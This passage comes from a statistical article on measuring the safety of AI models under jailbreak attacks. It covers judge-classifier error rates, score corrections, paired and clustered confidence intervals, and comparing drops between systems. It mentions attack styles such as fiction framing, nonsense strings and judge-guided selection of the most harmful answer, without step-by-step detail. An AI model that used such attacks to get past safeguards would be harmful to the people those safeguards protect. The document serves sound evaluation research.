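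Goel and colleagues do not use these rates to correct their scores. The rates give a shrinkage factor of 1 − 0.171 − 0.297 = 0.532, the highest of the five candidates. If the error rates were the same in both runs, the observed drop of 19.8 points would mean a true drop of about 37 points (19.8 / 0.532).

That result cannot be right, because with a false-alarm rate of 29.7%, even a system that always answered safely would score only 70.3%. The average clean baseline was 79.89%, and eleven of the twelve hazards had baselines above 70.3%. Correcting the overall baseline with these rates gives an impossible true score of 118%. The judge's false-alarm rate must have been lower on answers to the plain prompts, at most 20.1% on average and at most 11.1% for hate prompts.

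The rates may still describe the attacked run, since Goel and colleagues measured them on attack versions. In that case, the true attacked score would be 80.8%, and the true drop could be no more than 19.2 points. Its size would depend on the judge's error rates on the plain prompts. The paper does not give these for the text systems, so the table shows three possibilities. The middle row uses the rates that Goel and colleagues measured on plain prompts for the judge in their image-and-text trial.

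| Assumed errors on answers to plain prompts | True baseline | True drop |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 79.9% | −1 point |
| 5.5% missed harm, 9.0% false alarms | 87.0% | 6 points |
| 17.1% missed harm, 20% false alarms | 99.8% | 19 points |

So the same published scores could result from a large effect or from no effect. The attacks may well have worked, but reporting the average drop as 19.81 makes its size look much more certain than it is.

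Even under attack, the judge's error rates cannot be the same for every system. Two of the three systems graded "Very Good" at baseline were still graded "Good" under attack, so the judge labelled no more than about 23% of their answers unsafe. A false-alarm rate of 29.7% would have put them above that limit even if every answer had been safe.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than they would accept in version 1.0. They argue that it gives a stable signal across repeated runs, which is enough for grades that tolerate some noise. This is a reasonable defence of a ranking within one run, because a safer system still gets a higher score if the judge makes the same errors on every system. But even a perfectly stable judge can make more errors in one run than in another, so part of a fall in grade between the baseline and attack runs could come from the judge.

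### Errors that differ between systems

A judge's overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but the observed success rates average 46% for system A and 60% for system B.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed-harm rate | 24% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 30% |
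| Accuracy when half the answers are unsafe | 80% | 80% |
| Observed attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The error rates in the table follow from the other figures. They add up to 40% for each system, so the shrinkage factor is 0.6 for both. If each system's rates stayed the same in the clean run, the judge would shrink both drops by the same factor, and comparing the drops would be fair even though comparing the scores was not. However, the equal sums are a coincidence of this example.

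Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for a harmful response, an error they rarely made with other models. Other work found that judges based on language models prefer answers written by the same model, so Goel and colleagues suggest choosing a judge from a different provider than the systems under test.

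### How attacks change the judge's errors

An attack changes the form of an answer as well as its content. If a user disguises a request as fiction, the system may answer with a story, and some judges are bad at recognising harm in stories. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (*Know Thy Judge*, 2025) took 100 answers, half of them unsafe, and used a language model to rewrite each one in other styles. A person's labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels almost perfectly, so the rewriting had not changed how harmful the answers were. But when the answers were rewritten as stories, the missed-harm rate of one judge, the HarmBench classifier, rose from 12% to 36%.

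The table applies the error rates from this experiment to a hypothetical system whose true score falls from 80% to 60%. It assumes that the system gives ordinary answers to the plain prompts and responds to the attacks with stories.

| Judge | Missed harm, ordinary → story | False alarms, ordinary → story | Observed scores | Observed drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 64.8% → 66.0% | −1.2 points |
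| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 82.0% → 85.6% | −3.6 points |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 71.2% → 50.0% | 21.2 points |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 70.8% → 61.2% | 9.6 points |

With two of the four judges, a true drop of 20 points looks like a slight improvement. LLaMA Guard 3 gives nearly the right drop only because both of its scores happen to be too low by similar amounts, about ten points each. The individual rates are rough because each comes from only 50 answers.

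The measured drop shrinks if the judge misses harmful responses more often under attack than at baseline, and grows if it flags safe responses as harmful more often. If the true score under attack is 60%, a ten-point increase in the miss rate raises the observed score by 4 points, while a ten-point increase in the false-alarm rate lowers it by 6.

Some attacks add false alarms by making the system produce nonsense. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that strings of meaningless characters may confuse a system into making up an answer that sounds harmful but isn't, and judges often count such answers as successes. In one study they cite, the judge even flagged answers that were only placeholder symbols, until the researchers filtered them out.

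Attacks that use a judge to choose among many answers are especially likely to collect false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines this with 100 harmful requests, four open-weight models and five methods, one of which simply sends the plain request. Some of the methods generate many answers and keep the one that a judge rates most harmful, or use the judge's ratings to improve the attack. The researchers ran a judge called StrongREJECT on all the answers and had people label 6,642 that it had called harmful. The people agreed on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

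The study also tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these answers and found their average accuracy only slightly better than chance. That result overstates how unreliable the judges are in an ordinary test, because StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer in the selection, so the plain refusals that judges label easily were missing. The selection also can't be used to estimate how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it rated safe. The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. This removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, so the corrected rates may be too low.

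### Measuring the errors and correcting the scores

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method. Measuring an error rate of about 20% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 human labels, so measuring both kinds of error for 39 systems, on 19 attack types and the plain prompts, would take about 390,000 labels. Measuring separate rates is feasible in a test of a few systems, but researchers running a large benchmark would have to group similar attacks and check that the judge's errors are alike within each group.

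With the error rates in hand, a tester can work backwards to the true score:

true score = (observed score − missed-harm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − missed-harm rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. In the example with error rates of 10%, it turns 74% and 58% back into 80% and 60%.

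The corrected score is less certain than the raw one because the error rates are estimates. The correction also divides the uncertainty by Youden's J, so the uncertainty grows much larger when the judge is poor. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for both effects. They simulated a judge that wrongly accepted 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 10% of good ones, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. The usual 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

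A tester can also ignore the judge and use only human labels on a random sample of answers. This avoids assumptions about the judge and is often the better use of the labels. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven language-model judges, after correction, gave a more precise result than the human labels alone. One judge did on an easier benchmark. Their formula implies that a judge with equal error rates can never improve on the human labels if those rates exceed 14.6%, however many answers it labels. With its error rates, the MLCommons judge can't improve on them either, whatever the true score.

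Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's labels for every answer with human labels for a random sample. The tester subtracts the judge's score on the sample from the human score and adds the difference to the judge's score for the full run. If the judge labels 58% of the answers in the attacked run safe, and the human score on the sample is 2 points higher than the judge's, the estimate is 60%. A refined version called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts follow the human labels less closely.

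The next table compares these methods on the example with true scores of 80% and 60% and error rates of 10%. The judge labels 1,200 answers in each run, and people and the judge both label a further random sample of 200 from each run. In the row with shared rates, only the clean run has this further sample. The margins are for 95% intervals and treat the two runs as separate samples.

| Method | Expected drop | Margin | Human labels |
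|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw judge labels | 16 points | ±3.7 | 0 |
| Human labels only | 20 points | ±8.8 | 400 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates for each run | 20 points | ±8.7 | 400 |
| Rogan–Gladen, the same error rates for both runs | 20 points | ±5.3 | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20 points | ±7.2 | 400 |
| PPI++ | 20 points | ±6.2 | 400 |

The raw result has the narrowest interval, typically 12.3 to 19.7 points, but that interval excludes the true drop. With separate error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction is hardly better than human labels alone, because it uses the sample only to measure the judge's errors and ignores how many of the sampled answers were safe. Prediction-powered inference uses both pieces of information. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026)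 also found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen for yes/no verdicts.

### Reusing one set of labels

Using one set of error rates for both runs halves the number of labels needed and gives the narrowest corrected interval in the table. It works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates with and without the attack, and the evidence on restyled answers gives good reason to doubt that it does.

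Fiedler shows that correcting for a judge's errors can make a wrong result worse. The example compares two models, but the mathematics is the same for comparing two runs. On a set of biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the raw verdicts of two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, and neither interval included zero. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this confident mistake, but with one judge the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, at 14.9 and 13.7 points.

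The judges were very poor at assessing one of the two models, with Youden's J values of 0.09 and 0.18. Fiedler recommends calculating J for each model before correcting anything, and reporting the difference between the two values with a confidence interval. In a jailbreak test, this would mean calculating one value for the plain prompts and one for each attack. A small difference does not justify using the same error rates for both models. On a set of maths questions where the two models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction produced a false gap of 5.7 to 8.9 points.

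Prediction-powered inference fails differently when a tester reuses the clean run's human labels to correct the attacked run. In the example, the judge's score on the clean run is 6 points too low. Adding 6 points to both runs gives 80% and 64%, which leaves the drop at 16 points. Lee and colleagues show more generally that the method becomes biased when the share of good answers differs between the human-labelled sample and the test. A successful attack changes that share, so each run needs its own human-labelled sample.

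### Impossible results and unreliable labels

A corrected score below 0% or above 100% can mean that the error rates come from the wrong kind of answers, as with the MLCommons baseline, or from too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human-labelled examples of one class in one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers had confirmed 23. The formula could not recover any of them because there were no flagged cases to scale up.

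Researchers sometimes replace an impossible value with the nearest possible one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative rates to zero and states that its correction assumes constant error rates across 65,704 comparisons. Replacing values can hide a problem, because a reader who saw a corrected MLCommons baseline of 100% would not know that the formula had returned 118%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate from the start, but these help only if they are correct for the answers being judged.

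All these corrections assume that human labels are correct. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so they disagreed on a fair number of answers. The way testers collect labels can also bias them. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which tends to pull labellers towards that verdict and make the judge look more accurate than it is. Labellers should see the original request and the answer, but not the verdict, and should also label some answers that the judge called safe.

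## Is one system's drop larger than chance would produce?

In the invented test from earlier, an attack on 1,200 seed prompts lowered a system's safety score from 80% to 60%, and the 95% interval for the drop was about 17 to 23 points. The width of such an interval depends on how the tester calculates it and which sources of chance variation it includes. The intervals below treat the judge's labels as correct, so they leave out any uncertainty from labelling errors.

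### The interval for an absolute drop

To calculate the interval, the tester gives each prompt a value of 1 if its answer went from safe to unsafe, −1 if it went from unsafe to safe, and 0 if the verdict stayed the same. In the invented test, 300 prompts have a value of 1, 60 have −1 and 840 have 0. The average of these values is the absolute drop, 240 / 1,200 = 0.20, and their spread gives the standard error:

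variance = (300 + 60) / 1,200 − 0.20² = 0.26

standard error = √(0.26 / 1,200) = 0.0147, or 1.47 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the drop, from 17.1 to 22.9 points.

A paired comparison tests one system's drop by matching its clean and attacked verdicts on each seed prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for comparing two models on the same questions. The same formula works for one system, with the clean and attacked runs in place of the two models.

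An unpaired calculation treats the runs as if they used different prompts. The clean baseline has a standard error of 1.15 points and the attacked score one of 1.41. Adding the squares of these errors and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.83 points for the drop, and an interval from 16.4 to 23.6. This interval is wider than necessary because a prompt that gets a safe answer in plain form is also more likely to get one under attack. An unusually hard set of prompts therefore lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. An unpaired test would need about 1,850 prompts in each run to be as precise as the paired one with 1,200.

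How much pairing helps depends on how many items flip. All three rows in the table have a baseline of 80% and an attacked score of 60%.

| Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | Paired standard error | 95% interval for the drop |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 240 | 0 | 1.15 points | 17.7 to 22.3 |
| 300 | 60 | 1.47 points | 17.1 to 22.9 |
| 480 | 240 | 2.16 points | 15.8 to 24.2 |

In the last row, the paired error is larger than the unpaired one because every prompt that was unsafe in plain form became safe under attack. The wider paired interval is still the correct one.

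A reader can't calculate a paired interval from the two scores alone, so testers should publish the number of flips in each direction. Miller suggests reporting the correlation between the two sets of results, which works equally well. In the invented test, the correlation is 0.36 and the paired standard error is √(1.15² + 1.41² − 2 × 1.15 × 1.41 × 0.36), or 1.47 points.

### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a significance test for paired yes/no results in 1947. Like the coin-toss calculation described earlier, it uses only the prompts whose verdict changed. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

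(300 − 60)² / (300 + 60) = 160

If the attack had no effect, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 160 is far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

The formula is an approximation and works poorly with few flips. For the earlier split of eight flips to two, it gives a statistic of 3.6 and a p-value of 0.058, while the exact coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of 0.11. A common rule of thumb is to use the exact calculation when there are fewer than about 25 flips.

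Like any p-value, this one doesn't measure the size of the drop. Eight flips from safe to unsafe and two from unsafe to safe give the same p-value with 20 prompts, where the drop is 30 points, as with 2,000, where it is 0.3 points. The test also detects only a net change. If an attack turned 200 safe answers unsafe and 200 unsafe answers safe, the statistic would be zero even though a third of the 1,200 verdicts had changed.

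Random variation in the answers doesn't invalidate the test, because without an attack effect, safe-to-unsafe and unsafe-to-safe flips are equally likely. But the test is invalid on a baseline-safe subset, where flips can go in only one direction. In the earlier example, a second clean run gave unsafe answers to 96 of the 960 prompts that had been safe in the first. McNemar's formula gives a statistic of 96 for that subset, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of an effect, even though there was no attack.

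### The interval for a relative drop

The relative drop in the invented test is 25%, because the attacked score is 0.75 times the clean baseline. Both scores are uncertain, so the interval has to account for both. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose sampling error is closer to a bell curve than that of the ratio itself. With paired data, the standard error of the logarithm is

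√(number of flips / (safe answers at baseline × safe answers under attack)) = √(360 / (960 × 720)) = 0.0228

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a ratio between 0.717 and 0.784, or a relative drop of 21.6% to 28.3%.

A quicker method is to divide both ends of the absolute interval by the baseline. This ignores the uncertainty in the baseline, but here it gives nearly the same answer, 21.4% to 28.6%.

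The two methods can give very different intervals when the baseline is low. Suppose a system answers 20 of 100 plain prompts safely and 10 under attack, with 14 answers changing from safe to unsafe and 4 from unsafe to safe. The relative drop is 50%, with an interval of 10% to 72% by the logarithm method and 10% to 90% by the quicker method. The logarithm method is preferable, but with so few safe answers, both intervals are too wide to give a precise estimate of the attack's strength.

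### Prompts, answers and attack types

Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and the other from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. Adding questions reduces both parts, but collecting more answers to each question reduces only the second.

For the invented baseline of 80%, the second clean run separates the variance due to repeated answers from the variance due to the choice of prompts. The verdict changed from safe to unsafe on 96 prompts. Chance would produce about as many changes in the other direction, so about 16% of prompts got different verdicts in the two runs. Half of that proportion, 0.08, is the variance from repeated answers. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the choice of prompts accounts for the remaining 0.08.

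The standard error of the baseline is 1.15 points with one answer per prompt and would be 0.89 with five. An unlimited number of answers would lower it only to 0.82, and reducing it further would require more prompts. The tester has to average the verdicts on each prompt, because counting a prompt as unsafe if any of its answers is unsafe would be best-of-k scoring.

How much the variance falls with more answers per question depends on the test. In an example from Miller, the questions' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers per question then reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

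Miller advises against trying to remove the variation between answers by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely words. In the same example, a question with a 60% chance of success would then always succeed, and one with a 40% chance would always fail. The questions would differ more from each other, which would add as much variance as the tester had removed from the answers. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. If the chances of success are spread evenly between one third and 1, the average rises from 67% to 75%. A tester should therefore use the temperature at which people will use the system.

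The drop also varies with attack type, and whether to count this variation as sampling error depends on the claim. If a tester reports the drop under ten named attack types, the choice of types adds no sampling error, because the claim covers only those ten. If the claim is about jailbreaks in general, the ten are treated as a sample from all possible types, so the choice does add sampling error.

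The difference can be very large. In an earlier example, nine attack types each lowered a system's score by 2 points and a tenth lowered it by 60, for a mean of 7.8. If those ten were a random sample of attack types, the standard error of the mean would be 5.8 points, however many seed prompts the tester used. That figure is only a rough guide, because testers don't draw attack types at random and ten values with one extreme are too few for a reliable interval.

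### What the SafeDialBench intervals measure

Error bars from repeated runs may leave out the largest source of uncertainty. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 4,000 Chinese and English conversations in which a user tries to get unsafe answers. A language-model judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, and an attack counts as successful if the lowest score in the conversation is below 7.

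To check how reliable their results were, Cao and colleagues selected 300 conversations at random, 50 for each of six safety topics. They ran "3 tests" on each of 11 models and reported, for example, an attack success rate of 0.49 ± 0.01 for DeepSeek-R1. The ± figures are standard deviations in the tables, but Cao and colleagues call them confidence intervals in the text and conclude from their narrowness that the measurements are reliable.

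These figures measure how much the results varied when Cao and colleagues repeated the test on the same 300 conversations, so they don't include the variation from choosing those conversations. For a rate of 0.49, that choice alone gives a standard error of √(0.49 × 0.51 / 300), or 0.029, and a 95% interval from about 0.43 to 0.55.

In the same paper, Baichuan2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 0.66 ± 0.01 on the 300 conversations but 0.696 on the full benchmark. The difference of 0.036 is more than three times the printed spread, but it is within the ±0.05 expected from the choice of 300 conversations.

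The ± figures are also a weak guide to variation between runs. Three results with a standard deviation of 0.01 give a 95% interval of about ±0.025 around the long-run average on the same conversations. Cao and colleagues do not say what they repeated in each test. They set the models' temperature to zero, which should make the answers nearly identical each time, so the spread may come mainly from the judge.

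Repeated runs also can't reveal an error that affects every run equally. In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues tried three versions of the judge's instructions on 50 conversations per topic. ChatGPT-4o's success rates differed little between versions, with spreads of 0.01 to 0.03. But they averaged 0.71 over the six topics, the highest of the 17 models in that experiment, whereas ChatGPT-4o has the lowest rate in the main results. Cao and colleagues still describe the model rankings as consistent.

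*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) includes an author checklist that would have prevented some of this confusion. Its instructions are to state which source of variation the error bars capture, how they were calculated, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error.

### Many attack versions of one seed prompt

Suppose the tester now uses 20 attack types on each of the 1,200 seed prompts. The attacked run has 24,000 answers, but answers that come from the same seed prompt are not independent. A system that refuses one disguised version of a request is more likely to refuse the others. Statisticians call a group of related results, such as the 20 answers from one seed prompt, a cluster.

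The within-prompt correlation measures how alike the verdicts on versions of the same seed prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts on different prompts, and 1 if all versions of a prompt always get the same verdict. With *m* versions per prompt and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the score is larger than for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7

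With a correlation of 0.3, the 24,000 answers are equivalent to about 3,600 independent ones (24,000 / 6.7). The standard error of the attacked score is 0.82 points, compared with 0.32 if all the answers were independent. Adding more attack versions would barely reduce it, because even an unlimited number for each of these prompts would be equivalent to only 1,200 / 0.3 = 4,000 independent answers.

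The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but results for another kind of test suggest it is realistic. Miller reports a clustered standard error of 1.62 points and an ordinary one of 0.86 for MGSM, a set of 250 maths questions that each appear in ten languages. These errors imply a correlation of about 0.28. On two reading tests with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was 1.1 times the ordinary one in one case and 3 times in the other. The correlation varies so much between tests that testers should calculate it from their own results.

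The simplest correct way to calculate the drop's standard error starts with one value per seed prompt. That value is the clean verdict (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe) minus the share of the prompt's 20 attack versions that got safe answers. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 1,200 values divided by √1,200. When every prompt has the same number of attack versions, this gives practically the same result as Miller's formula for clustered, paired data.

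The table compares this method with two mistakes, assuming that each attack type lowers the score to 60% and that verdicts under attack are related to the clean verdicts as in the invented test.

| Calculation | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---:|
| Pair the clean verdict with each of the 20 versions and treat the 24,000 pairs as independent | 0.33 points |
| Treat all clean and attacked answers as independent and unpaired | 1.20 points |
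| Calculate one drop per seed prompt | 0.91 points |

The calculation with 24,000 pairs is the more serious mistake because its interval is almost three times too narrow. In the unpaired calculation, two errors partly offset each other. Ignoring the clusters makes the interval too narrow, and ignoring the pairing makes it too wide.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the clean run, which has only one answer per prompt. If clean answers vary as much as they did in the second clean run, collecting five per prompt would lower the standard error from 0.91 to about 0.55 points. This would require 4,800 more answers, compared with the 24,000 already collected under attack.

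### Resampling by seed prompt

The bootstrap is an alternative to these formulas. A computer draws 1,200 seed prompts at random from the test, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. Each prompt keeps its clean answer and all its attacked answers. The computer recalculates the drop for this set and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the drops form the interval.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average. The bootstrap is more useful for a relative drop or a drop under the worst attack type, since the same procedure works for any measure. The computer must draw each seed prompt together with all its answers, because drawing from the 24,000 answers individually would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow. If the seed prompts come in groups, such as ten variations on one idea, it should draw whole groups.

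Both clustered errors and the bootstrap need many clusters. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using school maths problems generated from templates, for which a model's true score was known. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when a set of 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it came from ten templates with ten problems each.

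Ordinary 95% intervals were equally wide with 100 templates and with ten, but they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 and only 51% of the time with ten. Resampling whole templates raised the 51% to 85%, still well short of 95%, because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ. A jailbreak test with ten attack types has the same problem if it is used to draw conclusions about other attack types.

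Qiu got coverage much closer to 95% by estimating the correlation from separate data and widening the ordinary intervals with the design effect. For single-answer scores on concentrated sets of problems, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. A tester who can test only a few clusters could estimate the correlation from an earlier test's results and widen the intervals the same way.

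Not every group of prompts is a cluster in this sense. In another of Qiu's experiments, the groups were 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when each test included only 12 of these groups, chosen at random, and 99% of the time when every test had the same mix of groups. Hazard categories in a safety benchmark usually resemble the fixed mix. If every repetition would use the same twelve hazards in the same proportions, the tester doesn't need to treat each hazard as a cluster.

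### Scores near 0% and 100%

The intervals so far, apart from the bootstrap, assume that sampling error follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for averages of many independent results. It works less well when a test is small or nearly all the answers get the same verdict. Three other kinds of interval are common for a single score:

- The Wilson interval contains every true rate that a significance test based on the normal curve would not reject, using the standard error that each of those rates implies.
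- The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each possible count. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time and often more, so it tends to be wider than necessary.
- The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, an assumption about which true rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible.

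The table applies them to two high safety scores. The score of 519 out of 520 is the clean baseline of Llama-2-7B-Chat from earlier.

| 95% interval | 98 of 100 safe | 519 of 520 safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 95.3% to 100.7% | 99.4% to 100.2% |
| Wilson | 93.0% to 99.4% | 98.9% to 99.97% |
| Exact | 93.0% to 99.8% | 98.9% to 99.995% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 93.0% to 99.4% | 98.9% to 99.95% |

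For 519 safe answers out of 520, the normal interval extends above 100%, which is impossible for a safe rate. Its lower end is a bigger problem in practice, because it implies an unsafe rate of at most about 0.6%, while the other three intervals allow about 1.1%. If every answer is safe, the normal interval has no width, as if the system could never fail. For 720 safe answers out of 1,200, all four intervals agree to within about 0.1 percentage points.

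Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using normal intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the known true score. The 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every test size.

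Bowyer and colleagues found similar failures in small tests with clustered or paired questions. Clustered standard errors did not solve the problem, because they also depend on a normal approximation. Only a Bayesian method that accounted for the clusters was reliable across the test sizes they tried.

Miller recommends normal intervals for tests with many questions and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues agree that these intervals work well with thousands of questions, but the two papers differ about smaller tests. Miller's worked examples apply the normal formula to HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it on tests that small.

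Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals are usually good enough when their assumptions hold, but point out that a tester can't easily know in advance how many questions that takes. They see little reason to risk using normal intervals, since the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse in large tests. This is convincing for a single safety score, because a Wilson interval takes one line of code.

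Their case for Bayesian intervals is less complete. Most of their simulations drew the true scores from the same prior that the Bayesian method assumed, which favours that method. When they ran simulations with a wrong prior, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones, but matching normal intervals is a low standard in small tests.

Whether a drop in a small test seems real can depend on the statistical method. Suppose a test has 20 prompts, and under attack the responses to eight turn unsafe, two turn safe, seven stay safe and three stay unsafe. The safety score drops by 30 percentage points. The normal paired interval runs from about 2 to 58 points and excludes zero, while the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.11.

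A Bayesian analysis can start from a prior that treats every possible split between the four outcomes as equally plausible. It gives a 97% probability that the true drop is above zero, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 50 points. Because the test is so small, the prior lowers the estimate noticeably, from 30 points to 25. With the 1,200 prompts of the invented test, the same analysis gives an interval of about 17 to 23 points, almost the same as the normal formula gives.

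### Wilson intervals with unpaired tests

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) is a current example of how these methods are combined. The researchers sent 100 jailbreak prompts to six open-weight models, with and without several defences. They used Wilson intervals because some rates were close to 0% or 100%, a sensible choice given that four of the six models had no successful attacks without a defence.

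Pratap and colleagues used a chi-square test to compare runs with and without a defence. They state that their tests are unpaired, meaning they treat the runs as separate samples, but both runs used the same 100 prompts. For one model, Granite 4.1, a defence lowered the number of successful attacks from 56 to 49, and they report a p-value of about 0.32.

A paired test could give a very different answer, depending on how many attacks changed outcome in each direction. If the defence blocked seven attacks that had succeeded and let through none that had failed, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.016. If it blocked 51 and let through 44, the p-value would be above 0.5. The totals of 56 and 49 fit both cases, so a reader would need the number of changes in each direction to know whether the defence helped.

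Clustering also affects an interval that Pratap and colleagues report. A defence that deletes part of the prompt missed successful attacks in 91 of 283 records (32%), with a Wilson interval from 27.0% to 37.8%. The records come from running the same prompts on the same models with three different amounts of deletion. If the three records for each prompt and model always agreed, the 283 records would be equivalent to only about 94 independent ones, and the interval would run from about 24% to 42%.

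## Do two systems' drops really differ?

An attack can cause statistically significant drops in two systems' safety scores even when there isn't good evidence that it hurt one more than the other. Comparing the systems requires estimating the difference in drops, which is one system's drop minus the other's. This difference has more sampling error than either drop because it is calculated from four scores affected by chance, while each drop is calculated from only two.

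Suppose a tester runs 200 prompts on each of two systems, with and without an attack.

| | System A | System B | Difference (B minus A) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean baseline | 95% | 80% | −15 points |
| Attacked score | 85% | 66% | −19 points |
| Drop | 10 points | 14 points | 4 points |
| Standard error of the drop | 2.96 | 4.38 | 5.29 |
| 95% interval for the drop | 4.2 to 15.8 | 5.4 to 22.6 | −6.4 to 14.4 |

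If every run uses its own prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two drops is √(2.96² + 4.38²), or 5.29 points. Both drops are clearly above zero, with p-values of about 0.001. But the difference of 4 points has a margin of error of about 10 points either way and a p-value of 0.45, so the test doesn't show which system lost more.

The margin shrinks if both systems answer the same prompts. The tester gives each prompt a value of 1, 0 or −1 for each system, as for a single drop, and subtracts A's value from B's. Suppose 25 prompts have a result of 1, mostly because B's answer turned unsafe and A's verdict did not change. Another 17 have a result of −1, and the other 158 have 0. (A result of 2 or −2 is possible when the two systems flip in opposite directions.) The average is (25 − 17) / 200, or 4 points, and the standard error is

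√(((25 + 17) / 200 − 0.04²) / 200) = 0.0323, or 3.23 points

The next table compares the possible designs for a hypothetical case in which 22 of A's answers turned unsafe and 2 turned safe, while 36 of B's turned unsafe and 8 turned safe.

| Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Different in all four runs | 5.29 points | −6.4 to 14.4 |
| Same in each system's two runs, different between systems | 3.94 points | −3.7 to 11.7 |
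| Same in all four runs | 3.23 points | −2.3 to 10.3 |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends intervals on paired differences because shared noise cancels out, as it does for a single drop. Using the same prompts for both systems helps moderately here, because the attack often succeeded on different prompts for each system.

Even the best design leaves the difference in drops uncertain, but the difference in attacked scores is clear. System B scored 19 points lower than A under attack, with an unpaired margin of error of about 8 points. A buyer who wants the system that is safer under attack can therefore choose A without knowing which system's score dropped more.

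### Significant for one system but not for the other

If an attack significantly lowers one system's score and has no significant effect on another's, that does not show that the second system resists the attack better. Testers sometimes draw this conclusion by comparing the two p-values instead of the two drops. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern state the problem in the title of their 2006 paper, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

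The problem also affects p-values far from the arbitrary 0.05 cutoff. Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would ignore. If two drops have these p-values and each has a standard error of 3 points, the drops are about 8.4 and 3.8 points. Their difference is 4.6 points with a standard error of 4.2, which gives a p-value of 0.28, so two equally vulnerable systems could easily produce these results.

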